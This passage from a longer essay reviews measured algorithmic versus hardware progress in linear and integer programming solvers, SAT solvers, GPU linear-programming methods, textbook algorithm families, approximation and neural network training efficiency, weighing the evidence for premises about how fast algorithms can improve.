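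Bixby's slides appear to contain the measurement behind this claim. In late 2002, he started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a linear program with 1,584,000 variables, using a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, and it took 29.8 days. On the same machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, making the 2003 version about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 one.

The algorithmic factor is therefore a measurement on fixed hardware, but the 82 years is probably an extrapolation, because it equals 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000. A computer from 1988 probably didn't have enough memory to load the model.

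Bixby also says the algorithm was Dantzig's simplex method. The 43,500-fold gain therefore came from better ways of implementing a method from 1947.

The speed-up on one model is a poor guide to the speed-up on others, though. On this model, the 2003 version of the solver was about 90 times faster than the 1997 version. But one of the earlier CPLEX studies reviewed in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) found an average speed-up of only 2.3 on 677 linear programs between 1997 and 2001. Bixby estimated that, over roughly the period of Grötschel's example, better algorithms sped up linear programming in general by a factor of 1,000 and faster machines by another 1,000.

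The production-planning model gained more partly because it was so hard for the old solver. The earlier studies repeatedly found larger gains on difficult problems:

| CPLEX versions compared | Average speed-up, all problems | Speed-up on difficult problems |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1997 to 2001 | 2.3 | over 20 |
| Integer, 1997 to 2002 | 12 | 528 |
| Integer, 2002 to 2012 | 4.7 | up to 79 |

The study behind the first row counted problems with more than 500,000 constraints as difficult. The other two studies used problems that the older version was slow to solve. This favours the new version, because the test set includes problems that happened to slow only the old version but leaves out those that happened to slow only the new one.

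### A million-fold gain in integer programming

Grötschel also cited an algorithmic speed-up by a factor of about 30,000 for integer programming between 1991 and 2008. Bixby's slides give 29,530, which he calculated by measuring the speed-up from each version of CPLEX to the next and multiplying the results. Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of these versions directly, on what seem to be nearly the same problems, and found an average speed-up by a factor of 67.9.

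The gap probably comes from the 30,000-second time limit, within which the 1991 version solved only 15 percent of the problems. A direct comparison leaves out the extra time that version would have needed for the rest, so it understates the gain. Multiplying the speed-ups between consecutive versions avoids this, because those versions can solve many of the same problems. But each speed-up may come from different problems, so the product may not equal the speed-up on any actual problem.

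Bixby then multiplied the earlier gains by those of Gurobi, a newer solver, and got a total speedup of 1.1 million times since 1991, or 1.8 times a year. He told his audience that a then-current solver on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than a 1991 solver on a then-current machine. This is Yudkowsky's comparison over 24 years instead of ten, and software clearly wins.

These figures changed in a later set of slides with the same title, where Bixby (2017) gives 1.3 million and 300. The speedups from Gurobi's first five upgrades multiply to 27.6 in the 2015 slides but 17.6 in the 2017 slides, although the software had not changed. Bixby does not explain the difference, but the collection of test problems may have changed. He also had a commercial interest in the result, since he developed CPLEX and co-founded Gurobi.

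### Old and new solvers from 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues made a more careful comparison. They ran commercial solvers from about 2001 and about 2020 on the same modern computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one, because a user could choose whichever worked best.

To measure hardware progress separately, they ran an old solver on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern machine. The solver was about 20 times faster on the modern machine, with individual results ranging from 16 to 47 times faster. In a second test, keeping all eight of the modern processor's cores busy roughly halved the speed of each core.

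| | Linear programs | Integer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20 times | 20 times |
| Algorithms | 9 times | 50 times |
| Both | 180 times | 1,000 times |

Algorithms for integer programs improved by an average of 22 percent a year, more than hardware did, but for linear programs hardware improved more. An old linear solver on the 2020 machine would typically have been about twice as fast as a new one on the 2001 machine. This counts against Yudkowsky's claim that modern algorithms on old computers usually beat old algorithms on modern computers, at least over twenty years. Bixby had already said that linear algorithms had made little progress since 2004.

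The algorithmic factors also include some hardware gains, because the new solvers could use up to eight cores, while most of the old ones could use only one. Koch and colleagues note that developers had also tuned their solvers on these public problems, which favours the new solvers.

These averages include only the problems that both generations could solve. Of the 240 problems from the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, a standard public collection, 149 could not be solved by any old solver within 24 hours, even on the modern machine. New solvers finished 123 of those in under ten minutes. The compute-equivalent gain on these problems is large, but its exact size is unknown.

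Koch and colleagues show that including such problems can produce almost any average. One has to assign the old solvers a time for each failure, and common choices are the time limit itself or 10 or 100 times the limit. The same results then give these "speed-ups":

| Time limit | Failure counts as the limit | As 10 times the limit | As 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
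| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

Dropping easy problems also raises the factor. The researchers therefore report the factor of 50 and the 149 unsolved problems separately, and advise against combining them. The measured gain also depends on the reference level through the choice of time limit.

Even on faster hardware, the old solvers would have failed on many of these problems. Giving them 24 hours instead of two, a twelvefold increase in computing, added only 14 solutions. Koch and colleagues say that when an unsolvable problem becomes solvable, the reason is almost always better algorithms. Once a problem is easy, further gains come mostly from hardware.

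They also found that progress in algorithms and progress in hardware had begun to work against each other. Better algorithms leave branch and bound with fewer parts to examine. The old solvers finished two of the 339 integer problems without any splitting, and the new ones finished 25 that way. But modern processors mainly offer more cores, which help most when there are many parts to examine at once.

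Five problems from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB remained unsolved despite substantial effort, and the old and new solvers took about the same time on one easy problem. Each new technique helps a smaller share of problems than the last, though Koch and colleagues say every solver release still brings significant gains.

### Twenty years of SAT solvers

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared new solvers on old hardware with old solvers on new hardware. The old machine was a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III, running a modern operating system, and the new one was a 2019 server. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems.

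| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 machine | Solved on 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Old solvers combined | | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| New solvers combined | | 124 | 198 |

New software on the old machine and old software on the new machine each solved 124 problems, counting every problem that at least one of the three solvers finished. Individually, the new solvers did slightly better, solving 77 to 106 problems, compared with 71 to 93 for the old solvers. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

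Grasp solved only three more problems on a computer twenty years newer. Exponential growth in running time may be part of the reason, but the same upgrade let siege solve 56 more, so there must be another reason. It may be the memory limit, which was the same on both computers.

Much of the progress appears only when software and hardware change together. On average, an old solver on the old machine solved 53 problems. New software alone raised this to 94 and new hardware alone to 80, but both together raised it to 191. About 70 of the 138 extra solutions required both changes. The clearest example is MapleSat19, which was the best of the six solvers on the new machine but worse than both other new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware.

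The choice of problems limits how far the result generalises. Fichte and colleagues deliberately avoided problems that were out of reach for the old solvers or too large for the old computer. The problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and developers had often used them to tune their solvers.

They also tested programs by Donald Knuth, who had written solvers from several periods in the same style, without tuning them for particular machines. On the new computer, his version of the basic 1962 method solved 4 problems and his clause-learning solver solved 98. On the old computer, they solved 6 and 31 respectively, so clause learning helped far more on the new one. Simplifying the formula beforehand raised the 1962 method's total on the new computer from 4 to 45.

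Researchers disagree about how much SAT solvers have improved since then. Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, two pioneers of clause learning, have said there has been no major breakthrough for almost two decades. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) set out to refute this in *The SAT Museum* by running past competition winners on identical computers, with 5,000 seconds per problem. According to their slides, *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (2023), Grasp solved 7 of the 400 problems from the 2022 competition, the 2001 version of Chaff solved 47, the 2008 version of MiniSat solved 190, and Kissat, the 2021 winner, solved 284.

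Both sides can cite these numbers. Solvers kept improving after 2008, but no later gain was as large as the rise from 7 to 190. Biere and colleagues found mostly slow progress, with occasional jumps when developers introduced a new technique, such as simplifying the formula. They acknowledge that all of them had a stake in the competitions as participants or organisers, and that developers train new solvers on old competition problems. They also cite a study of a different use of SAT solvers, in which recent winners did not generally beat MiniSat. More recently, SATLUTION's evolved solvers narrowly beat the 2025 competition winner.

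### Linear programs on graphics processors

Koch and colleagues wrote that, as of 2020, no leading linear or integer solver used graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform thousands of simple calculations at once. Huang and colleagues report that Gurobi's developers still considered GPUs unsuitable in 2023. By October 2026, Gurobi, Xpress, COPT and two other widely used solvers had GPU methods, according to *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026).

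The change required a different algorithm. Simplex and interior-point solvers have to solve sets of equations, which is hard to divide among thousands of cores. The *primal-dual hybrid gradient method* (PDHG), which researchers first developed for image processing, avoids this. In the factory problem, it adjusts a plan and a set of prices in turn:

1. It makes more of any product whose profit exceeds the cost of its machine and inspection time at current prices, and less of any product that loses money.
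2. It raises the price of any resource that the plan overuses, and lowers the price of any that the plan leaves idle, though never below zero.

The plan eventually settles at 3 and 1.5 batches, and the prices at 1.5 and 0.5. Each step mostly multiplies the problem's coefficients by a list of numbers, which suits a GPU well. On its own, though, the method can take a very large number of steps.

Researchers sped up the method by restarting it. In Lu and Tang's version, every step averages the new point with a fixed starting point, which the solver occasionally replaces with a more recent one. They prove that, if restarts are suitably spaced, each one cuts the upper bound on the distance to a solution by a factor of about 2.7. How many steps this takes depends on the problem. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025) surveys this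 and other refinements. *cuPDLPx* (2025) attributes its results to algorithmic and programming improvements that make better use of GPUs.

The largest reported gains are on very large problems. In *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) tested their solver, SHARDLP, on problems from an earlier Google study, which had used Gurobi and Google's PDHG solver, PDLP, on ordinary processors.

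| Problem | Gurobi, ordinary processors | PDLP, ordinary processors | SHARDLP, GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design Match | 32.4 hours | 9.3 hours | 232 seconds (2 GPUs) |
| TSP-Gaia-10M | 28.1 hours | 3.0 hours | 243 seconds (1 GPU) |
| Supply Chain | 2.5 hours | 18.9 hours | 162 seconds (1 GPU) |
| Production Inventory | 5.8 hours | not solved | 2,305 seconds (1 GPU) |
| TSP-Gaia-100M | not solved | 21.1 hours | 593 seconds (8 GPUs) |

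The last problem has 1.185 billion variables. SHARDLP solved it about 128 times faster than PDLP had, or 81 times faster when including the time to load the problem and write out the solution. It also solved a synthetic problem with 13.6 billion variables on 76 GPUs.

These speed-ups do not divide neatly between algorithms and hardware. On Supply Chain, switching from Gurobi to PDLP on ordinary processors made solving more than seven times slower, but SHARDLP, which runs a refined version of PDLP's algorithm on a GPU, was 55 times faster than Gurobi. New hardware alone would not have produced this gain, because Gurobi's older methods could not make good use of it. SHARDLP's gain over PDLP also combines the effects of newer chips and improvements to PDHG since the Google study.

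Adding GPUs does not always make a solver faster, because the GPUs have to exchange results. On a shipping problem, Deza and colleagues found that 4,000 steps took 107 seconds on one GPU and 113 on four. They reduced communication by skipping GPUs that had nothing to contribute to a calculation, which made the solver 1.27 to 1.52 times faster on Design Match.

Simplex and interior-point methods still outperform the newer PDHG method on medium-sized problems. In tests reported in *D-PDLP* (2026), the commercial solver COPT used the two older methods to solve 50 benchmark problems. A PDHG solver on four GPUs solved 46 and took almost twice as long on average.

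PDHG also usually stops at a less accurate answer. According to *Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms* (2026), relative error tolerances are commonly one part in 10,000 in academic papers and one part in a million in commercial versions. Both are much looser than the standard for simplex and interior-point methods, so a speed-up at lower accuracy is not a pure compute-equivalent gain. An extra step called *crossover* can turn the approximate answer into an exact corner solution, but takes more time.

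Integer programs have benefited less from GPUs so far. Different parts of a branch-and-bound search may need different calculations, but a GPU works best when all its cores do the same thing. The search also has to recognise parts that contain no valid plan, which earlier GPU solvers did unreliably. Lu and Tang designed H-PDLP to prove that no valid plan exists in such cases, and released 229 test problems without a valid plan, most taken from deep inside branch-and-bound searches.

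## How often a problem allows a much faster algorithm

Chess programs and integer-programming solvers are weak evidence for premise 3, that large improvements on present methods remain to be found. People write about them partly because they have improved enormously, and algorithms for other problems may have improved much less. Computer scientists have proved theorems about how fast an algorithm for a given problem can be, and more recently they have counted how often textbook algorithms improve.

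### Sorting, where improvement has almost ended

A *lower bound* is a number of steps that no algorithm for a problem can beat. The standard example concerns *comparison sorting*, in which a program puts a list in order by comparing two items at a time. Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, gives a short proof along these lines:

1. A list of n different items can start in any of n! orders. The program has to rearrange each one differently, so its comparisons must tell them all apart.
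2. Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons can tell apart at most 2ᵏ orders. The program therefore needs 2ᵏ ≥ n!, or k ≥ log₂(n!).
3. At least half of the factors in n! are n/2 or more, so k is at least (n/2) log₂(n/2). The number of comparisons must therefore grow at least as fast as n log n.

For a million items, log₂(n!) is about 18.5 million. *Merge sort*, which sorts small groups and merges them into larger ones, never needs more than about 19 million comparisons, so no comparison sort can reduce this worst case by more than about 2.5 percent.

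The bound applies only to programs that work by comparing items. To sort a million exam marks between 0 and 100, a program can count how often each mark occurs and then write the marks out in order. This takes two passes and no comparisons between marks. The bound also describes the worst case, so a program can use fewer comparisons on a list that is already partly in order.

### The worst case in planning

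Classical planning problems, such as delivering packages by truck, can be far harder than sorting. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a classical planning problem has a plan is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A polynomial-time algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem would provide one for every problem in the class, including satisfiability. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

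A problem with a short description can require an extremely long plan. Suppose a planner must get three lamps on together. It can switch on lamp A at any time. It can switch on B only while A is on, which turns A off. It can switch on C only while A and B are both on, which turns both off. The shortest plan is A, B, A, C, A, B, A. Each further lamp of this kind doubles the length of the plan and adds one action. With 60 lamps, the shortest plan has about 10¹⁸ actions, and a computer listing 10⁹ actions a second would take 36 years to finish.

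But a plan can also be a rule, and "switch on the first lamp that is off" always works here. Bylander's theorem applies to planners that must handle every possible problem. A planner for one kind of problem may have a shortcut, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did for block stacking. Finding the shortest block-stacking plan is harder. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau showed in 1992 that it is *NP-hard*, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for the travelling salesman problem and hundreds of others.

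Bylander also identified restrictions that make planning easier. If actions never make a fact false, a planner can find a plan in polynomial time, although finding the shortest one is still NP-hard. This is why FF can quickly calculate a heuristic from a version of the problem without delete lists.

### Search methods averaged over every possible goal

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which seems to rule out better search methods. It applies to a finite set of plans and a finite set of possible scores, where a goal gives each plan one of the scores. A search method tries one plan at a time, without repeats, and chooses each new plan based on the plans it has already tried and their scores.

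Wolpert and Macready proved that any two such methods have the same chance, averaged over all possible goals, of producing any given list of m scores. Every measure of performance that depends only on those scores, such as the best score found, therefore has the same average for both methods.

The proof is short for methods that make no random choices. Suppose there are N plans and s possible scores. For a given method, a list of m scores determines which m plans the method tried, so it fixes the goal's scores for those plans. The other N − m plans can have any scores, so exactly s^(N−m) goals produce that list, whichever method the planner uses. For example, with three plans and scores of 0 or 1, there are eight possible goals. Given two tries, every method finds a plan that scores 1 in six of the eight cases.

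The average gives every possible goal equal weight, and almost none of those goals resemble one a person would set. If there are 10²⁰ plans and each gets one of two possible scores, describing a typical goal takes about 10²⁰ bits, because each plan's score has to be listed separately. The length of a delivery route, by contrast, takes only a few lines to define. Similar routes also tend to have similar lengths, so a program can look for a better route by making small changes to a good one.

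The theorem also assumes that a search method can get information about plans only by scoring them one at a time. Branch and bound uses the goal's formula to rule out whole groups of plans. Alpha–beta uses the rule that combines the scores of final positions into the value of a move. Whatever those scores are, it never examines more final positions than an exhaustive search, and often examines far fewer.

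As Salamon and colleagues argued, useful methods exploit regularities in real problems. Premise 3 depends on how many of these regularities current methods do not yet exploit, which we cannot learn by averaging over all possible goals.

### Problems with no fastest program

Manuel Blum's *speed-up theorem* of 1967 seems to support premise 3. Choose any computable function r, such as r(t) = 2ᵗ. Blum proved that there is a yes-or-no problem for which every program has a much faster rival. If a program takes T(x) steps on input x, some other program solves the same problem in T′(x) steps, where

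r(T′(x)) ≤ T(x)

for all but finitely many inputs. With r(t) = 2ᵗ, if the original program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on an input outside those exceptions, its rival takes at most 1,000. The rival has a faster rival of its own, and so on without end.

Any program for such a problem can be replaced by a much faster one. But Blum constructed these problems for his proof, and they do not resemble scheduling or route planning. The theorem does not show that endless improvement is common. It also provides no way to find the faster program, which may be slower on every input short enough to use in practice.

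### Easier inputs and approximate plans

Some writers have used results about worst cases to argue that AI cannot become much better than people at real tasks. Ramez Naam, for example, argues that most interesting problems become so much harder with size that extra intelligence achieves little. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that the proofs usually concern methods that must find the exact best answer to every possible input. Practical programs can relax these requirements:

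- They can accept a bad worst case that seldom occurs. Quicksort has a worse worst case than merge sort but is usually faster.
- They can specialise, as the program for sorting exam marks does.
- They can settle for a plan that is nearly the best. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length.
- They can change the problem. A warehouse owner can paint lines on the floor so that robots do not have to find their way as people do.

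The world tour is a good reply to Naam, but it provides little support for premise 3. A perfect algorithm might find a tour with much less compute, which would save money, but that tour would be at most 0.0474 percent shorter. Branwen also points out that an AI could use more efficient code, specialised chips or more machines. The chips and machines are hardware scaling, so they do not support the claim that better algorithms remain to be found.

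### A survey of 113 textbook problems

The US president's science advisers claimed in 2010 that algorithms had improved far more than processors in many areas, citing the 43,000-fold gain on one production-planning problem. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tested the claim on a much wider range of problems. From 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, they collected 113 *algorithm families*, each made up of algorithms that give exact solutions to the same problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case running time grew more slowly as the problem got larger. On average, a family had eight algorithms but only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

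The *maximum subarray* problem allows a much faster algorithm than the first one found. The problem is to find the run of neighbouring numbers in a list that has the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, −6, the answer is 4, −1, 2, which adds up to 5. The first method, from 1977, added up the numbers between every possible start and end point, which takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. In 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that takes about n steps. It goes through the list once and calculates the best sum of a run ending at each number. This sum is the larger of the number itself and the number plus the best sum ending just before it. Each sum is calculated from the previous one, so the method is a form of dynamic programming.

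For a list of a million numbers, these changes reduced the work by a factor of about 10¹². Spread over 1977 to 2020, that is an improvement of 90 percent a year, but it all came in the first five years. No later algorithm can have a lower growth rate, because a program has to read every number in the list.

Sherry and Thompson calculated yearly rates like this for 110 families and compared them with a standard measure of processor speed:

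| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even on large problems. Fourteen percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, mostly because researchers replaced an exponential algorithm with a polynomial one. The median family improved faster than hardware only at a problem size of about a trillion.

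The often-quoted figure of 43 percent therefore applies to problems of size one billion. The largest linear programs have more than a billion variables, but a timetable or delivery route may have only hundreds or thousands of parts. For planning problems of that size, the figure is closer to 18 percent.

An earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, divided the algorithms into 128 families instead of 113. In that draft, 45 percent of the families beat hardware on the largest problems, and 13 percent had the most extreme gains. The results therefore do not depend much on how researchers group the algorithms.

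### Practical speed and worst-case growth

They depend much more on measuring worst-case growth. Sherry and Thompson did not count a change from one exponential or factorial algorithm to another as an improvement, because both are impractical on a problem of size one million. Under this rule, Held and Karp's algorithm does not count as an improvement for the travelling salesman problem, and neither do the later methods that solved far larger tours exactly.

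The survey does not count better implementations of an old algorithm either, so it excludes the 43,000-fold gain that impressed the president's advisers. It also leaves out most of the measured progress in integer programming and satisfiability, because the new solvers still take exponential time in the worst case. The survey therefore understates progress on many problems that planners face.

It can also overstate progress, because the first algorithm in a family was often an exhaustive search. In matrix chain multiplication, one of the families with extreme gains, the task is to find which order of multiplying a series of matrices takes the fewest operations. For 20 matrices, an exhaustive search has to check about 1.8 billion orders. For n matrices, a 1973 dynamic programming method takes about n³ steps, and a 1981 method takes about n log n. The gain over exhaustive search is enormous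 when n is one million, but nobody would have used exhaustive search on a problem of that size.

The survey would also overstate progress if many of the new algorithms were galactic, with huge constant factors. Sherry and Thompson checked this by counting the steps in the first and last algorithms of 65 percent of the families. Including constant factors hardly changed the results. They warn that constant factors may matter more in the remaining families, since complicated algorithms are harder to analyse and may have larger constants. Counting steps also leaves out the time a processor spends waiting for memory, which made a large difference in the matrix multiplication example.

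### How much room is left

Premise 3 is about future improvements, and a problem whose algorithms have improved greatly may have none left. Liu reports that researchers have since proved that no method for matrix chain multiplication can have a growth rate below n log n. She looked for such lower bounds for 113 families, closely following Sherry and Thompson's list. For 64 percent of them, the best algorithm already matched the lower bound. For another 15 percent, the gap between the two grows more slowly than the size of the problem.

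This result is weaker evidence against premise 3 than it looks, because an algorithm classed as "optimal" may still have room for improvement. The 64 percent includes 22 families whose best algorithm and lower bound are both exponential. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps and one that takes 1.1ⁿ are both exponential, yet at n = 100 the second takes about 10²⁶ times fewer steps. Many of these lower bounds assume the conjecture P ≠ NP, under which no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. On its own, this conjecture does not rule out algorithms whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial.

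For other problems, the known lower bound is too weak to show how much faster an algorithm could be. For linear programming, the only lower bound Liu lists is the time it takes to read the problem. A much faster linear solver could therefore exist, but the gap between the best known algorithm and this bound is not evidence that one does.

Estimates of the share of algorithms that are optimal also vary. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) put it at around half in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, citing both Liu's thesis and a later working paper. Liu points out that textbook problems are probably better studied than most, so other problems may have more room for improvement.

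Improvements have become rarer. Researchers lowered the growth rate of about a third of existing families in the 1970s, but 7 percent in the 2010s. If that rate continues, a given textbook problem has about a one in fourteen chance of an improvement over the next decade. The improvement may also be small, as the 2025 shortest-path algorithm was. Some of the decline is because researchers have already found optimal algorithms, which cannot be improved.

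### Approximate answers

Sherry and Thompson included only exact algorithms, although many planners need only a good plan. Li and colleagues looked for approximation algorithms with a proven limit on their error, using a similar list of 118 problems. Approximation had significantly lowered the growth rate for about a fifth of the problems. Of the problems whose exact algorithms take longer than polynomial time, between a quarter and a third have a polynomial-time approximation.

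The travelling salesman problem shows how much time an approximate answer can save. Researchers spent 136 processor-years finding the exact shortest tour of 85,900 stops. A much faster algorithm, whose running time grows as the cube of the number of stops, finds a tour at most 1.5 times the shortest length. When distances are straight lines on a map, other algorithms can get as close to the shortest length as the user wants. Their running time is close to linear in the number of stops, but with a large constant factor.

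Approximation has proven limits too. Finding the fewest fire stations that can reach every house in a region is an example of the *set cover* problem. A fast algorithm can guarantee a solution with at most about ln n times the minimum number of stations, where n is the number of houses. For a million houses, that factor is about 14. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for set cover can guarantee a significantly smaller factor on large problems.

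For any given problem size and error limit, 85 to 90 percent of the 118 problems gained no noticeable speed from approximation. But Li and colleagues found no approximation algorithms for 60 of the problems, and none with a suitable analysis for another 30. Some of these problems have yes-or-no answers, so it is hard to define a nearly correct one, while others have attracted little interest. If nobody has tried to approximate a problem, the lack of a speedup is weak evidence that approximation would fail.

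The survey also leaves out methods that work well without a guarantee, such as FF's search for a plan. Guarantees describe only the worst case. The fast tour algorithm is guaranteed to find a tour at most 50 percent longer than the shortest, while the tour of 1.9 million cities came within 0.05 percent of the shortest length. Li and colleagues suggest that answers learned by neural networks will often lack guarantees too, because so few textbook problems have good approximation algorithms. This is a reasonable concern about reliability, but the lack of a guarantee does not imply that the answers will usually be bad.

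### Memory and parallel computing

A faster algorithm may need more memory, as Held and Karp's does. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, examined more than 800 algorithms for 118 problems. For 17 percent of the problems, users have to choose between a faster algorithm and one that needs less memory, and this share has grown over time.

In nearly 80 percent of the families, no later algorithm's memory use grew more slowly with the size of the input than the first algorithm's did. There was often little to improve, since 84 percent of the problems have an algorithm whose working memory grows no faster than the input. In the other 20 percent, the savings outpaced improvements in the speed of memory chips. That is a low standard, because memory access has become only 3 percent faster a year since 2000, as Rome and colleagues estimate.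 Most of the savings also outpaced the growth in the chips' capacity, which was 24 percent a year.

Parallel algorithms divide work among many processors, while sequential algorithms perform one step at a time. Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, found that since the 1980s, more problems have had improvements in parallel algorithms than in sequential ones. Most of the parallel algorithms did not slow the growth of total work as problems get larger, so they are not algorithmic progress. But they can let a planner use hardware that would otherwise go unused, as the new linear solvers do on GPUs.

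Li and colleagues put the speed-up from parallel computing at around 10 to 100 times on a personal computer and up to about a million times on a supercomputer. For an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps, a million-fold speed-up raises the largest n it can solve in a given time by only about 20.

### Measured progress in six domains

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at how well programs performed in practice instead of at proofs about their worst cases. She collected competition results, rating lists and published records in satisfiability, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Her findings included:

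| Task | Progress up to 2013 | Contribution of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 rating points a year for four decades | About half, but very uncertain |
| Go | About one stone of handicap a year for three decades | Around half |
| Physics simulation | Varied | Roughly half |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year for two decades | Unclear |
| Satisfiability competitions | Solvers improved by 5 to 15 percent a year | Not estimated |
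| Integer programming | Speed of some solvers roughly doubled each year | None, since the tests used the same modern hardware |

Overall, Grace estimated that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware, which would make them a third to a half of all progress. This gives some support to premise 5, because algorithms that match hardware on average could still exceed it in some periods and on some tasks. But the estimate is not evidence that they normally exceed it by much.

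The estimate is rough, and Grace called her report "a collection of first glances". AI Impacts repeats the estimate "with low confidence" in *Trends in algorithmic progress*. Machine learning in particular has changed a great deal since 2013.

Grace also warned that people tend to report on problems where progress has been unusually fast. The physics simulations came from a report that advocated large-scale simulation, and integer programming had attracted attention because of its speed-ups. She preferred competitions because their organisers plan the tests before they know the results. In satisfiability, competitions showed slower progress than studies that chose their problems afterwards. Later work on integer programming supports her warning. Koch and colleagues found that algorithms improved by an average of 22 percent a year from 2001 to 2020, far less than a doubling.

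Sherry and Thompson reduce this bias by drawing on textbooks, but they do not remove it. Textbook authors like problems with elegant solutions, so the sample may contain too many past successes. It also includes many problems that a planner would never face, such as finding the longest palindrome in a text. Neither survey is a random sample of new planning problems, so we cannot use either to estimate the probability that such a problem has a much faster algorithm.

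### Smooth averages and sudden changes

Grace found that most progress was incremental and fairly smooth from year to year, although progress in chess had been uneven in the five years before her report. Sherry and Thompson found large but infrequent improvements, in contrast to the steady growth of hardware. These findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Sherry and Thompson counted changes in the growth rate of an algorithm's running time, which are always sudden, and left out the small refinements between them. Grace measured whole programs, which combine many techniques and are used on many kinds of problem.

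Suppose a solver competition has 100 problems, and each year a new trick makes one of them 1,000 times faster while the other 99 stay the same. The geometric average speed then rises by about 7 percent a year, which would look smooth on a graph. Grace saw something similar in satisfiability, where steady average gains came from improvements that varied widely between problems.

Whether to expect the sudden gains described in premise 4 therefore depends on what the planner has to do. A planner that solves only one kind of problem could improve suddenly if somebody found a much faster algorithm for it. A general planner is more likely to improve gradually, unless one idea helps with many kinds of problem at once. Clause learning did this for satisfiability, and the 1998 version of CPLEX did it for integer programming by combining old techniques.

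Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias offers a possible explanation for why algorithms have improved at about the same rate as hardware. There may always be plenty of good ideas for algorithms, but researchers need better computers to explore them. If so, sequential algorithms should have started improving more slowly when sequential hardware did, while parallel algorithms continued to improve.

The surveys of growth rates do not fit Hanson's explanation well. According to Li and colleagues, progress in exact sequential algorithms peaked in the 1970s, decades before single processors stopped getting rapidly faster. Progress in parallel algorithms peaked in the 1980s, long before most computers had several cores. But researchers can prove a growth rate on paper, without running a program. The explanation is more plausible for solvers and chess programs, whose developers choose techniques by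 testing them on thousands of problems or games. For these programs, slower progress in hardware could also slow the discovery of better algorithms.

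## Algorithmic progress and computing power in neural network training

Training a neural network is also a search toward a fixed goal. The program adjusts the network's parameters, sometimes billions of them, to lower a score called the *loss*. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the network predicts the next piece of text. Developers have found much better ways to do this since 2012, but they have also used far more compute and text. Estimates of what algorithms contributed range from less than 2 times a year to 60 times a year.

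### Separating algorithms from compute and data

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a result and find the least compute that reaches it. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom by winning an image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency had grown about 1.7 times a year. The *Direct Approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, uses a higher figure for computer vision. That figure comes from a 2022 study by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who estimated growth of about 2.5 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 1.8 to 6.

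Few developers train a language model just to match an old one, so researchers have to use models trained for other reasons to estimate how much compute better algorithms save. Suppose this year's best model beats last year's but used four times as much compute. To measure the new algorithm's contribution, researchers need to know how well last year's algorithm would have done with four times the compute, which nobody has tested.

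In 2024 Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a formula to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen about threefold each year, or 22,000-fold in total. But later models usually have both better algorithms and more compute, so the data contain few examples of one without the other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this might lower the 22,000-fold estimate by about a factor of ten.

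Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, separated the two by using families of models that a developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, based on 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

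C = k log F + b

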